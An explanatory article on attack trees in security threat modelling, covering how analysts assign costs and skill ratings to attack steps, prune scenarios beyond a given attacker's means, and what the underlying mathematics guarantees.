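# Attack trees with costs: ruling out threats beyond a realistic attacker's means

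## Attack trees, STRIDE and the idea of a realistic attacker

An attack tree is a diagram of the ways someone could attack a system. The attacker's goal is at the top, and each level below breaks it into smaller steps, until an analyst can judge each one separately. Security engineers have drawn attack trees for voting systems, payment cards, industrial control networks and ordinary buildings.

Attack trees become more useful when each step has values for its cost, the skill it requires and the attacker's chance of being noticed. Suppose the defender expects a thief who has $50,000 and wants to avoid prison. The defender can set aside the attacks that are too expensive or too risky for that thief and spend money on stopping the others. This works only if the tree contains the attacks that matter and the values are roughly right, and both are open to doubt.

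### Opening a safe

The standard introduction is the cryptographer Bruce Schneier's magazine article *Attack Trees* (1999), which uses a locked safe as its example. An attacker can open the safe by picking the lock, cutting through the metal, arranging beforehand for a faulty installation, or learning the combination. Any one of these is enough, so the goal is an OR node. Learning the combination is also an OR node, because the attacker can either find it written down or get it from someone who knows it, through bribery, blackmail, threats or eavesdropping.

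To eavesdrop, the attacker has to listen to a conversation and also get somebody to say the combination during it. Eavesdropping is therefore an AND node, which requires all of its children. The steps at the bottom of the tree, which the analyst does not break down any further, are the leaves, and the tree for the safe has nine of them.

The simplest use of the tree is to mark every leaf as possible or impossible and pass the marks upwards. An OR node is possible if at least one child is possible, and an AND node is possible only if all of them are. In *Method and apparatus for analyzing information systems using stored tree database structures*, a patent on the technique filed in December 1996, Schneier (1998) marked listening as possible and getting someone to state the combination as impossible. Eavesdropping requires both, so it is impossible. In the magazine version, the only possible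 attacks on the safe are cutting it open and bribing someone who knows the combination.

The patent already defines the mark "possible" relative to a particular attacker whose resources, time and ability the analyst knows.

An attack scenario is a minimal set of leaves that together achieve the goal, meaning that none of them can be left out. Bribing the owner and also cutting the safe open is not a separate scenario, because either one is enough. *An ontological lens on attack trees* (2025) makes the same point with the theft of a PIN. Stealing the victim's notebook is one scenario, and intercepting transactions that use weak encryption is another, with two leaves. All three leaves together also yield the PIN, but they are not a minimal attack. The safe has eight scenarios, seven with a single leaf and one with the two leaves that make up eavesdropping.

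### What the steps cost, and for whom

Few attacks are impossible, but most differ in cost and difficulty, so Schneier replaced the two marks with other leaf values, mainly monetary costs. The patent gives a cost for every leaf, including $60,000 for the bribe and $20,000 for the threat. The article has these two figures the other way round, and the table follows the article for them. Schneier invented all the numbers for illustration.

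| Leaf | Cost | Special equipment? |
|---|---|---|
| Cut open the safe | $10,000 | yes |
| Bribe someone who knows the combination | $20,000 | no |
| Pick the lock | $30,000 | yes |
| Threaten someone who knows the combination | $60,000 | no |
| Find the combination written down | $75,000 | no |
| Blackmail someone who knows the combination | $100,000 | no |
| Have the safe installed improperly | $100,000 | no |
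| Listen to a conversation (half of eavesdropping) | $20,000 | yes |
| Get someone to state the combination (other half) | $40,000 | no |

Each parent node gets its cost from its children by one of two rules. An AND node costs the sum of its children's costs, so eavesdropping costs $60,000. An OR node costs as much as its cheapest child, because an attacker with a choice will take the cheapest option. Learning the combination therefore costs $20,000, the price of the bribe, and opening the safe costs $10,000, the price of cutting it open.

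Now suppose that the contents are worth only $100,000. Schneier advises worrying only about attacks that cost less than that. This rules out blackmail and the faulty installation, which cost exactly $100,000 each, but six of the eight scenarios remain, so a cut-off this high does not save the defender much work.

A second value on each leaf records whether the attack needs special equipment. An attacker without any can't cut open the safe, pick the lock or eavesdrop, so the cheapest attack left is the $20,000 bribe. Schneier then asked what happens if the owner pays the person who knows the combination a better salary, so that a successful bribe costs $80,000. The cheapest attack without special equipment rises to $60,000, "presumably to hire the thugs to do the threatening". The raise adds $60,000 to the cost of the bribe but only $40,000 to the cost of the cheapest attack, because threats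 are now cheaper than bribery. It achieves nothing against a burglar who owns cutting gear, since cutting open the safe still costs $10,000.

The same tree gives different answers for different attackers, so the analyst has to specify who is attacking. An attacker profile is a set of limits assumed for one kind of attacker, such as budget, skill, access and tolerance of being noticed. In the profiles Schneier sketched, organised criminals can pay for expensive attacks and will risk jail, terrorists may be willing to die, and bored graduate students who study a system's security usually will not bribe or blackmail anyone. Pruning means excluding the scenarios that exceed a given profile's limits. The next section gives the exact calculation.

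Pruning can also mean removing nodes that duplicate others or that an existing protection already prevents. Shostack (2014), a former Microsoft security engineer, recommends this in his textbook *Threat Modeling*, but he prefers to mark such nodes and leave them in the diagram so that later readers can see they were considered. The same is worth doing for attacks that are merely too expensive, because prices change.

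Leaf values also depend on the attacker profile more than the procedure suggests. O'Reilly's *An Alternative*, a passage on attack trees from a handbook about securing servers, notes that its cost estimates assume an attacker who hires other people for each task. A skilled intruder who works alone spends time instead of money, and the analyst might do better to estimate that time. The analyst therefore can't look up a single true price for a leaf and compare it with each attacker's budget.

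Schneier's more practical example was PGP, a program for encrypting e-mail. Users at the time argued about whether its keys should be 1,024 or 2,048 bits long. His tree for reading someone's encrypted message showed that this choice mattered little, because an attacker could record the victim's keystrokes, photograph the screen or tamper with the program on the victim's disk far more easily than break the encryption. Reaching this conclusion didn't require precise prices, only the knowledge that breaking the encryption was much harder than the other attacks.

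No calculation can correct for a missing branch. Schneier told analysts to pass the tree to a colleague, over months if necessary, and admitted that they might still forget an attack. In Shostack's example, the tree for attacking a safe omits pouring liquid nitrogen over the metal and then hitting it with a hammer. Nobody can tell from the diagram that this step is missing, because there is no set number of children a node should have.

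In the patent, Schneier tried to deal with this by adding leaves labelled "unknown attack", which the analyst gives a low cost after a short search and a high cost after a long one. An OR node takes the cost of its cheapest child, so if a low-cost unknown leaf sits directly under the goal, the estimated cost of attacking the whole system depends on how long the analyst spent looking for attacks.

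### STRIDE

One common remedy for forgetfulness is a checklist. Kohnfelder and Garg (1999), in *The threats to our products*, a memo inside Microsoft, recommended STRIDE to all of the company's product teams for use while they were still designing. The name is made of the initials of six types of threat:

- Spoofing: a person or program successfully impersonates another.
- Tampering: an attacker alters data or other resources without authority.
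- Repudiation: a user can deny having done something.
- Information disclosure: someone obtains information that they should not have.
- Denial of service: an attacker makes a resource unavailable to its intended users.
- Elevation of privilege: someone gains access that the system normally reserves for others.

In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen describe the procedure in four steps. The analyst begins with a data flow diagram, a map of how information travels through the system. It shows external entities (users and outside systems), processes (running software), data stores (such as databases) and the data flows that connect them. The analyst also writes down security assumptions, for example that users must log in or that an attacker can listen to the network.

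The next step pairs each element of the diagram with the types of threat that can affect it. An external entity gets spoofing and repudiation. A data flow or a data store gets tampering, information disclosure and denial of service, and a process gets all six. Even a modest diagram with two external entities, three processes, two data stores and eight data flows produces 52 pairs.

For each pair the analyst then consults a threat tree. Microsoft's reference book has twelve, which resemble attack trees but are templates for any system. One, for example, covers tampering with a data flow, and its branches are concrete ways of doing it. The analyst keeps the branches that fit and discards those that the written assumptions rule out. If the system has no protected connections, for instance, the analyst discards the branch about an attacker who sits between two parties on such a connection. Finally,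 the analyst documents what remains.

Discarding branches by assumption is a coarse kind of pruning, because an assumption either holds or doesn't. Most of the assumptions also describe the system. The analyst doesn't record what a threat would cost the attacker, or what skill it would take, in any of the four steps. STRIDE lists threats without estimating their cost, and Kohnfelder and Garg described identifying threats as only the first step.

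People who want to prioritise threats have therefore added a later step to rank them. *Threat Modeling* (Shevchenko, Chick and colleagues, 2018), a survey of twelve methods from the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, describes several ways to do this. Microsoft's DREAD scores each threat for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, number of affected users and discoverability, and averages the scores. Another method, presented in 2016, builds attack trees for five of the six STRIDE types and fills them with scores from CVSS, a public system for rating the severity of software flaws.

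These scores rank threats against each other but do not show which attackers could carry them out. A DREAD average mixes the harm to the victim with the difficulty for the attacker, so a devastating attack that only a rich government could mount may score the same as a minor one that anybody could. To prune a STRIDE list by attacker, the analyst still has to attach costs, skills and access requirements to each threat. The list also has to be reasonably complete, and Scandariato and colleagues found that their students overlooked many threats.

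### Why a burglar is not like rust

Fault trees, an older engineering tool, have the same shape as attack trees, but their leaves are chance failures with probabilities, such as a stuck valve or a rusted hinge. Bell Labs introduced fault trees in 1961 to study ballistic missiles, and the nuclear industry took up this kind of analysis after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979.

In his patent, Schneier described safety as security "with entropy as the attacker" and wrote that the analysis can be exactly the same. Budde, Kolb and Stoelinga (2021), in *Attack Trees vs. Fault Trees*, agree that the two kinds of tree share a structure, with the same gates and the same smallest sets of leaves, which safety engineers call minimal cut sets. But the calculations differ, and for the same tree they get a probability of 0.35 for an attack and 0.455 for a failure.

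An AND node with leaf values that produce exactly these results shows why. It combines a required step of probability 0.7 with a choice between two alternatives of probabilities 0.5 and 0.3. An attacker who can try only one alternative picks the better one and succeeds with probability 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. If the alternatives instead occur by chance, both may occur, so the probability of at least one is 0.5 + 0.3 − (0.5 × 0.3) = 0.65, and the total is 0.7 × 0.65 = 0.455.

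Times also combine differently. Two components wear out in parallel, so the time until both have failed is the longer of their two lifetimes. A lone burglar who must switch off the alarm and then silence the dog needs the sum of the times for the two steps.

When pruning an attack tree, it matters that an adversary chooses among the leaves. In Schneier's safe example, the attacker switched to threats when bribery became expensive. Accidental failures such as rust do not respond to defences in this way. An attacker's limits can also remove a scenario altogether, because nobody in the assumed group will carry out an attack that none of them can pay for. A safety engineer cannot exclude a component failure on these grounds, since it does not depend on a budget, and even an improbable failure adds a little to the total probability.

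### The premise of 1998

Attack trees grew out of fault trees over about a decade. In *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling*, a survey of more than thirty related techniques, Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer start the history with the "threat logic trees" that Weiss published in 1991. Weiss's example was an intruder who wants administrator privileges on a UNIX computer, and he already calculated values from the leaves upwards. Amoroso followed with "threat trees" in 1994. Kordy and colleagues credit the name "attack tree" to a 1998 paper by Salter, Saydjari, Schneier and Wallner, although Schneier's patent application is older and uses the term throughout. Schneier's 1999 article brought the idea to a wide audience.

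*Toward a Secure System Engineering Methodology* (Salter, Saydjari and colleagues, 1998) came out of a working group sponsored by the US National Security Agency. According to *Attack Tree Origins*, a page by the attack-tree software vendor Amenaza, two of the four authors worked for that agency and a third for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Their interest in adversaries fits that background. They describe possible adversaries by their resources, access and risk tolerance, look for weaknesses over the system's whole life, and then compare the two. They hold that countermeasures are needed only for attacks that match an adversary's resources and objectives.

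Resources and objectives are separate tests, and failing either one rules out an attack. Schneier's $100,000 cut-off concerns objectives, because a thief may well have $150,000 but has no reason to spend it on a safe that holds less. The same cut-off would be a mistake against someone who wants to embarrass the owner, or who needs one document from the safe to start a war. The market value of the contents doesn't matter to that person, so only their limited resources can justify pruning attacks from the tree.

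Excluding attacks beyond the attacker's means saves a lot of work when the attacker profile is right, but overestimating an attack's cost is more serious than underestimating it. An underestimate wastes the defender's money on protection against an attack nobody will attempt, whereas an overestimate removes the attack from the list, so the defender builds nothing against it. Schneier warned that leaf values change as attacks become easier, so an attack that was rightly excluded when the analyst drew the tree can become feasible later, when the defender has no countermeasure for it.

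## How to prune a tree to one attacker's means

To prune an attack tree, the analyst first gives every leaf a value for each resource an attacker might lack. The analyst then combines these values into totals for each attack scenario and discards the scenarios whose totals exceed the attacker profile.

### Combining the leaf values

Ingoldsby (2021), in *Attack Tree-based Threat Risk Analysis*, describes the procedure used in his company Amenaza's attack-tree software. He picks leaf values that would influence an attacker's choices, usually money, technical ability, time and the chance of being noticed. Money is the easiest to estimate objectively, since two analysts who price the same equipment in several shops will get similar figures. An expert has to rate the skill required. Other requirements are yes or no, such as whether the attacker must be physically present or already be a trusted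 insider.

For skill, Ingoldsby suggests a scale from 1 to 100:

| Rating | Who could do it |
|---|---|
| 1–10 | Anyone, with no technical skill at all |
| 10–20 | An average office employee |
| 20–30 | A "power user", or a "script kiddie" who runs attack programs that others wrote |
| 30–40 | Someone with professional IT training |
| 40–50 | A senior programmer or network administrator |
| 50–60 | The same person with research facilities |
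| 60–70 | A world-class expert |
| 70–80 | Practically nobody, though the task is possible in theory |
| 80–90 | Nobody, as far as experts believe |
| 90–100 | Nobody, demonstrably or provably |

How values combine at an AND node depends on whether the attacker uses up the resource. Costs add, as they did for the safe, because the attacker can spend the same money only once. Skill can be reused, so a scenario requires only the highest skill rating among its leaves. For example, a script kiddie can carry out two steps rated 30 each, but adding the ratings would wrongly imply that the scenario requires a world-class expert.

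The total time depends on whether the steps happen in sequence or in parallel. If one step takes three days and another takes two, an attacker who must finish the first before starting the second needs five days, while a team that works on both at once needs three. A yes-or-no requirement applies to the whole scenario if any leaf in it has that requirement.

OR nodes need no such rule when the analyst works through the scenarios one at a time, because each scenario uses only one child of an OR node and takes that child's values.

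### A payroll file

The following example and its numbers are invented. An attacker wants to read a company's payroll file, and there are four ways to do it. Skill is rated from 1 to 10.

| Scenario | Leaves | Total cost | Skill needed | Also requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Phish a password, by tricking an employee into typing it on a fake page ($200, skill 2), and defeat the second factor, a code sent to the employee's phone ($300, skill 3) | $500 | 3 | |
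| B | Bribe an employee ($20,000, skill 1) | $20,000 | 1 | Tolerance of being noticed |
| C | Break into the office ($100, skill 2) and decrypt a stolen backup ($0, skill 9) | $100 | 9 | Physical presence |
| D | Buy an unpublished software flaw and use it ($100,000, skill 4) | $100,000 | 4 | |

The first attacker works remotely, with $400 and skill 4. Phishing and defeating the second factor would cost $100 more than the attacker has. Paying the bribe or exploiting the software flaw is far too expensive. The office break-in is cheap, but the attacker would have to be on site and then decrypt the backup, which takes much more than skill 4. All four scenarios are therefore pruned, and on these figures this attacker poses no threat to the company.

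A criminal group with $50,000 and skill 5 that doesn't mind being noticed still can't afford the software flaw, and it can't decrypt the backup even if its members can get to the office. But it can phish the password and defeat the second factor for $500, or bribe someone for $20,000. The company would do well to start with the second factor, because that scenario is the cheaper one for the group. If the company stops there, the group can still use the bribe.

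The analyst has to compare whole scenarios with the profile because the lowest values in the tree may come from different scenarios. The cheapest scenario costs $100 and the least demanding one needs skill 1, but no single scenario has both values.

### Checking leaves and checking scenarios

Testing each leaf separately against the profile and deleting those that fail is quicker, but it gives the wrong answer for the remote attacker with $400 because it doesn't add up costs. Phishing the password costs $200 and needs skill 2, and defeating the second factor costs $300 and needs skill 3, so both leaves pass. Doing both costs $500, which is more than the attacker has.

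If a single leaf costs more than the attacker has, every scenario that contains it does too, so deleting that leaf can't remove an affordable attack. Testing leaves first is a reasonable way to shrink a large tree, provided that the analyst then checks the total cost of each remaining scenario, which may still exceed the attacker's budget.

Lenin, Willemson and Sari, in *Attacker profiling in quantitative security assessment based on attack trees*, build this distinction into their definition of an attacker profile. The budget has to cover the total cost of all the steps, while the attacker's skill has to match the difficulty of each step separately. They also test time step by step, on a scale of seconds, minutes, hours and days. This suits their model, where the attacker launches all the steps simultaneously. For one person who must phish a password before using it, the same test repeats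 the mistake with the $400, because two steps may each fit into the hours available and still take too long together.

Adding everything up causes the opposite error, which is more dangerous because it makes an attack look harder than it is. In the payroll example, the skills for phishing and for the second factor would add up to 5, and the analyst would exclude an attacker with skill 4 who can easily do both. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2023), a certification guide from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, requires evaluators to rate the entire attack path. They may not rate the steps separately and add the points, because that would count the same tools and expertise several times.

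Now suppose someone starts selling a kit for defeating the second factor, and the cost of that step falls from $300 to $150. The whole scenario then costs $350, which is within the remote attacker's budget. Any price up to $200 for that step would bring the scenario back within budget, so an analyst can record this threshold next to the discarded scenario and watch the step's price.

Researchers have designed query languages for such questions. *ATM* (2023) uses a small satellite as its example. An analyst can ask whether any attack gives access to the ground station's database for a cost under 20, or what minimum skill is needed to cut the satellite's communications if gathering information and phishing takes a skill of 20. *Querying Fault and Attack Trees* (2024) applies the same language to a water network, with a query for the minimal cost of contaminating the water if an attack with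 a malicious USB device costs 40. The analyst can change a value for one query without altering the original tree.

This only works if the analyst keeps the scenario on file. The Common Criteria (2022), an international security standard, requires product evaluators to keep such a record. If they find a flaw that only an attacker stronger than the assumed one could exploit, the product still passes, but they report the flaw as a "residual vulnerability".

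### How much pruning removes

Ingoldsby's example of a weak attacker is a juvenile delinquent who wants to burgle a house and has $50 and few technical skills. Pruning removes the scenario of digging a tunnel under the house, which is too expensive and too difficult for this attacker, but keeps the one of breaking down a door. He says pruning often rules out 75% of the attacks in a tree.

This figure comes from the experience of Ingoldsby, who sells attack-tree software. He does not say how many trees it is based on or which attackers he pruned them for. Amenaza Technologies' product demonstration, *Introduction to Pruning*, shows a more striking cut of roughly 92%, from more than 500 scenarios to about 40. The company chose the tree for this demonstration and also chose the attacker, a script kiddie who can spend $100.

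Even an accurate percentage would be hard to interpret, because the number of scenarios depends on how finely the analyst divides the steps. Suppose the payroll analyst replaces "decrypt a backup" with ten different ways of decrypting it, each requiring skill 9. The tree now has thirteen scenarios instead of four, and the criminal group can still carry out only two of them. The share that pruning removes rises from 50% to 85%, even though the payroll file is no safer than before.

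AND nodes make such counts grow quickly. In Ingoldsby's illustration, an AND node with five subtrees of fifteen scenarios each has 15 to the fifth power, or 759,375, combinations. He knows of a real tree for critical infrastructure with tens of billions.

He reduces the number of scenarios before he considers any particular attacker. If one scenario requires no more resources than another, gives the attacker at least as much reward and does the victim at least as much harm, he drops the other. In one tree of attacks on Microsoft Windows, this left 14 of 800 scenarios. Two analysts could report very different percentages for the same attacker and computer if one pruned the tree before this reduction and the other pruned it afterwards.

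The effect on what the defender does is a better measure of pruning than the number of scenarios discarded. In the payroll example, pruning the tree for the criminal group directs the defender's attention to the second factor and to bribery, and it would do so whether it discarded two scenarios or eleven.

### Why $51 should not be so different from $50

Ingoldsby calls pruning "quick and dirty" and raises three objections to it. The first is that pruning either keeps a scenario or removes it completely. A $50 limit implies that the delinquent is equally willing to spend any sum up to $50 and would never spend $51. A small error in the price of a step or in the attacker's budget can therefore remove an attack that matters.

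He also objects that pruning considers each resource separately. A scenario that would use up nearly all of an attacker's money, skill and tolerance of being noticed is kept, just like one that needs hardly any of them, though a real attacker would consider the combined burden. Pruning ignores motivation too, because the profile's limits stay the same whatever the reward, even though people will spend more on something they want badly.

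He replaces the fixed limit with a curve for each resource. The curve starts at 1 for spending nothing, which any attacker is willing to do, and falls to 0 at the most the attacker could provide. In between, it can be flat where the attacker spends freely and steep where the attacker becomes reluctant.

Breaking down the door of the house costs the delinquent $25 for a battering ram, needs a skill of 10 out of 100, and has a noticeability of 0.3. Ingoldsby reads willingness values of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.95 off his three curves and multiplies them:

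0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.77

In the other scenario, the attacker steals the garage-door opener from the car and then breaks down the door between garage and house. This costs $30, needs the same skill and is slightly less noticeable, so its feasibility is 0.79 × 0.9 × 0.97 = 0.69. Simple pruning would keep both scenarios and treat them alike, but with the curves, the garage route comes out a little less feasible. Ingoldsby multiplies the values because an attacker who lacks one necessary resource can't carry out the attack, and a single value near zero brings the product close to zero.

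Ingoldsby points out that multiplying the values makes every attack look less feasible as the analyst adds detail. An attacker with plenty of everything might score 0.9 on each of five resources, but the product is only 0.59. He therefore switches to the geometric mean, the *n*th root of the product of *n* values, which gives 0.92 for the door and 0.88 for the garage.

Taking the geometric mean weakens his reason for multiplying. An attacker who can barely provide one of five resources might score 0.01 on it and 1 on the other four. The product of these scores is 0.01, as it should be, but their geometric mean is 0.40.

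To include motivation, Ingoldsby also scores the reward. The garage route brings in $18,000 instead of $15,000 and offers more opportunity for vandalism, which he assumes the delinquent values more than money. The reward scores are 0.61 for the door and 0.81 for the garage. Multiplying them by feasibility gives 0.56 for the door and 0.71 for the garage, so the garage is now the more likely choice even though it is harder to carry out.

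Which attack ranks higher can also depend on the formula. For a thief who cares only about money, the two hauls are worth 0.78 and 0.82 on Ingoldsby's curves. The door scores higher, 0.60 to 0.57, if feasibility is measured by the simple product, but the garage scores higher, 0.72 to 0.71, if it is measured by the geometric mean. Both calculations use the same burglar, house and curves, so small differences between such scores don't mean much.

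The curves are guesses. Ingoldsby knows of no research into the spending habits of juvenile delinquents that would support the exact shape he draws, but he argues that it is more plausible than a sudden drop at $50. He hopes the final score matches the fraction of encounters in which an attacker would carry out the attack, but accepts that this is hard to prove. His main argument is that the score behaves correctly when the attacker has ample resources or none, though a great many different curves would pass that test.

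In the payroll example, a curve softens the cut-off but can still exclude a real threat. Suppose the remote attacker's willingness to spend falls in a straight line from 1 at $0 to 0 at $400. When the second factor gets cheaper and the scenario's total drops to $350, willingness is 0.125, so the attack returns gradually, whereas the simple cut-off would have brought it back in full. At the original $500, willingness is still 0. If the attacker really has $600, the curve wrongly excludes the attack, just as the cut-off did. Ingoldsby therefore insists that analysts get at least the limits right to within an order of magnitude, even without good intelligence about the attacker.

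A defender can rely less on a single limit by doing the calculation for many budgets. *Cost-damage analysis of attack trees* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2023) shows how to calculate the most damage an attacker can do with a given amount of money, and also the whole trade-off between cost and damage. A defender who isn't sure whether the attacker has $400 or $600 can then check whether the possible damage jumps between those two sums. If it does, the budget estimate deserves more work.

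For skill, a sharp limit is even less realistic than for money, because people sometimes succeed at tasks that are too hard for them. Pieters, Hadžiosmanović and colleagues, in *TRESPASS*, a short paper from a European research project, compare a strict cut-off with a gradual curve. The attacker has skill β and the step has difficulty δ, and the probability of success is

P = e^(β−δ) / (1 + e^(β−δ))

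When skill equals difficulty, the attacker succeeds half the time. In the example, the attacker has skill 1. One attack has two steps with success probabilities of 0.5 and 0.62, so it succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.62 = 0.31. Another attack, cracking a password, is a single step with a success probability of 0.38, which corresponds to a difficulty of about 1.5.

A strict cut-off keeps the two-step attack, since neither step is harder than 1, and discards the password attack, even though the password attack was more likely to succeed. An attacker may be less likely to get through several manageable steps than a single harder one. The maximum rule for skill doesn't account for this, because it uses only the difficulty of the hardest step.

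### Probabilities in place of limits

An analyst can also drop the profile and give each leaf a probability. Bryant (2025), in *Predicting Cyber Attack Probability using Probabilistic Attack Trees*, proposes this for American military systems, with an imaginary drone as his example. Each probability is the chance that an attack would succeed once the adversary has decided to try it. Bryant leaves it to intelligence experts to judge whether the adversary would try.

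Bryant takes the leaf probabilities from records where they exist. One study found 83 insiders who leaked American defence information between 1985 and 2017, among a workforce of two to three million. He puts the chance that any one person is such an insider at about one in a million, then raises it to one in 100,000 in case nine out of ten are never caught. With 200 operators, the chance that at least one is such an insider is then about 0.002. But the one in a million is a yearly rate of known cases, so the chance that such an insider is among the operators today would also depend on how long these insiders stay in their posts.

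Where there are no records, Bryant asks experts to judge combinations of a few factors and fits a simple statistical model to their answers. His model for one type of component needed a survey of 45 questions. An earlier version with more factors would have needed 720, which was impractical. For the remaining leaves he asks experts directly, though he warns that people tend to be overconfident and to give different answers to the same question at different times.

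At an AND node, he multiplies the probabilities of the steps. To send the drone a false navigation message, for example, an attacker must control a device on its internal network (0.01) and then get the message through (0.45), so the probability is 0.0045. At an OR node, he calculates the chance that at least one alternative works, which is 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) for two alternatives with probabilities *p* and *q*.

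Ingoldsby argues against applying fault-tree arithmetic to hostile acts, because an intelligent attacker won't take an easy first step unless they expect to manage the harder ones that follow. In the payroll example, nobody would phish the password without some plan for the second factor. Multiplying probabilities at an AND node avoids this problem if the analyst assumes the attacker attempts the whole scenario and estimates each step's probability given that the previous steps succeeded.

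Bryant's method also makes it harder to change the attacker. Pieters and colleagues point out that if an analyst has given a step a 0.2 chance of success with a script kiddie in mind, there is no obvious way to update that number for a national security agency. They recommend recording the difficulty of each step in the tree and the attacker's skill in a separate profile, and calculating the probability from the two. The analyst can then change the attacker by replacing only the profile. If each leaf had a single probability that combined difficulty and skill, the payroll analyst would have to estimate all six leaves again for the criminal group.

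Bryant handles uncertainty better than simple pruning does. An expert can estimate the chance that an attacker takes over the drone's ground station as a range, such as 1–15%, instead of a single figure of 7%. The range means there is a 90% chance that the true value is in it. A computer then draws values from all the ranges many times and reports the spread of results at the top of the tree. The same technique would also work for costs. If phishing plus the second factor might cost anything from $350 to $650, with every value equally likely, there is a one-in-six chance that it fits a $400 budget. An analyst who sees this is less likely to discard the scenario than one who sees a single estimate of $500.

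Bryant also keeps leaves that he thinks can't succeed. The drone's designers made it accept only encrypted commands, so he gives the step of switching it to unencrypted communication a probability of 0. He leaves the step in the tree so that testers will still consider it, and notes that a small positive number might be wiser, in case an adversary finds a way round the design.

Bryant claims that one advantage of probabilities over a rating of "medium" is that later tests can contradict them. This is still a proposal, and he lists validation on real, complex systems as future work.

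### Attackers who buy what they lack

The objection that pruning considers each resource in isolation is most serious for money and skill, because an attacker can pay skilled people to help. The criminal group in the payroll example has $50,000 and skill 5, so the analyst discarded the office break-in because decrypting the backup needs skill 9. But that scenario costs only $100, so the group could still carry it out if a specialist would decrypt the backup for $30,000.

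The analyst can represent this in the tree by turning "decrypt a backup" into an OR node with two children, doing it oneself ($0, skill 9) or paying a specialist ($30,000, skill 1). The second option produces a new scenario that costs $30,100 and needs only skill 2, for the break-in. Under the ordinary rules, this scenario stays in the criminal group's tree if someone can get into the office. However, the analyst has to look for such purchases wherever a step exceeds the attacker's skill, and know roughly what they cost.

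The scenario with the unpublished software flaw already includes a purchase of this kind. It needs only skill 4 because the $100,000 pays for someone else's ability to find the flaw. A brilliant programmer with $400 might find a flaw without buying one, but the tree doesn't include that attack, so a company that pruned by cost would conclude that it was safe from that person.

Money can also make up for other means an attacker lacks. In the example from O'Reilly, burglary is expensive because nobody will risk prison for a small fee, and a corruptible employee of an internet provider also wants compensation for a possible criminal record. The $100 cost of breaking into the payroll office therefore applies to a burglar who accepts the risk personally. An attacker abroad would have to pay someone much more, but could then meet the physical presence requirement without travelling.

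Time can also substitute for skill. Lenin and colleagues point out that a less skilled attacker with enough time may be as likely to succeed as a more skilled one in a hurry. Machines can replace human effort. Ingoldsby gives the example of the German military, which trusted its Enigma cipher during the Second World War. The Germans were right that no group of people could work through all the possible settings by reasoning alone, but they didn't expect the Allies to build machines to do it. Attackers can sometimes get help for free. The Common Criteria warn evaluators that information and sophisticated attack tools on the internet may substantially increase what a given attacker can do.

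Pieters and Davarynejad (2015), in *Calculating Adversarial Risk from Attack Trees*, object that in existing methods, investing more in a step does not make it more likely to succeed. They try to deal with this by replacing each step's fixed price with a function that relates investment to the probability of success, and then calculate how the attacker would best invest. For example, an attacker might have a one-in-three chance of defeating the second factor for $300 and be almost certain to defeat it for $3,000. This is more realistic, but the analyst has to estimate a whole curve for each leaf, even though a single price was already uncertain.

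For most trees, adding a leaf for hired help is the more practical solution. A rich attacker can hire a world-class expert, rated 60 to 70 on Ingoldsby's skill scale, if one is willing. But no expert can carry out a step that really belongs above 70, so such a step still protects the system.

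## What the mathematics guarantees

For the payroll file, the analyst could list all four scenarios and add up the cost of each. This is impossible for a tree with billions of scenarios, so attack-tree software usually works from the leaves upwards, as Schneier did for the safe, giving each node one value without listing the scenarios. Several research groups have worked out when this shortcut gives the same answer as the full list. Their results take the tree and the leaf values as given, so the answer can still be wrong if the analyst forgot an attack or got a price wrong.

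### A tree as a set of attacks

Proving a calculation correct requires a definition of the right answer. *Foundations of Attack Trees* (Mauw and Oostdijk, 2005) provides one by treating a tree simply as the set of attacks it describes. A leaf stands for one attack with one step. An OR node collects the attacks of all its children. An AND node joins one attack from each child, in every possible combination.

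The example tree shows ways to get a free lunch in a restaurant. In one branch, the attacker orders a meal and then leaves without paying, either through the bathroom window or by running. The AND node combines the order with each way of leaving, which gives two of the tree's six attacks.

This definition does not depend on how the analyst arranged the branches. To steal a password by watching someone type it, an attacker approaches the victim, makes small talk and observes the keystrokes. One analyst may group the first two steps under "prepare victim", and another may group the last two under "collect password". Both trees describe the same attack, so a correct calculation must give the same result for both.

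### When the shortcut works

Mauw and Oostdijk describe a calculation by its value domain: a set of values, one operation for OR nodes and one for AND nodes. These are common examples:

| Question | OR node | AND node |
|---|---|---|
| What does the cheapest attack cost? | minimum | sum |
| How little skill is enough? | minimum | maximum |
| How fast is the fastest attack, with steps in parallel? | minimum | maximum |
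| How likely is the most promising attack to succeed? | maximum | product |

Neither operation may depend on the order or grouping of the children. The AND operation must also distribute over the OR operation, which is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose the payroll attacker can phish the password for $200 or buy it from an old leak for $50, and then has to defeat the second factor for $300. The shortcut picks the cheaper password first and then adds the $300. The full list adds the $300 to each password and then picks the cheaper total. Both give $350:

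300 + min(200, 50) = min(300 + 200, 300 + 50)

Mauw and Oostdijk prove that if a value domain meets these conditions, the value at the top of the tree equals the value calculated from the list of attacks. In the earlier example of an AND node over five subtrees with fifteen scenarios each, the list has 759,375 entries. If each subtree is an OR node with fifteen leaves, the shortcut finds the cheapest attack with only 70 comparisons and four additions.

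Some reasonable questions don't meet the conditions. Mauw and Oostdijk's example is the cost of defending against every attack, calculated by finding the cheapest step to block in each attack and adding up those costs. Suppose the payroll company can protect the second factor for $1,000, and can stop phishing or deal with leaked passwords for $2,000 each. The list has two attacks, and protecting the second factor is the cheapest way to stop either one, so adding $1,000 for each gives $2,000. Working up the tree instead gives $1,000, the cheaper of securing the password for $4,000 and protecting the second factor for $1,000.

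The tree gives the sensible answer here, because the company has to protect the second factor only once. The failed condition shows that the two procedures give different results, but the analyst still has to decide which procedure fits the question.

### Pruning node by node

Software can also prune as it works up the tree, by deleting every node whose value exceeds the attacker's limit. Mauw and Oostdijk also state a theorem that this leaves exactly the attacks that pruning the full list would leave, provided the limit satisfies two conditions. If a combination of steps meets the limit, each step must meet it alone, and if a choice meets the limit, at least one of its options must. A budget satisfies both conditions.

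The payroll example with the leaked password contradicts this conclusion. The two ways to get the password cost $50 and $200, the second factor costs $300, and the goal costs at least $350. Every node is within the budget of an attacker with $400, so the software deletes nothing. But the tree still contains the attack that combines phishing with the second factor, for a total of $500.

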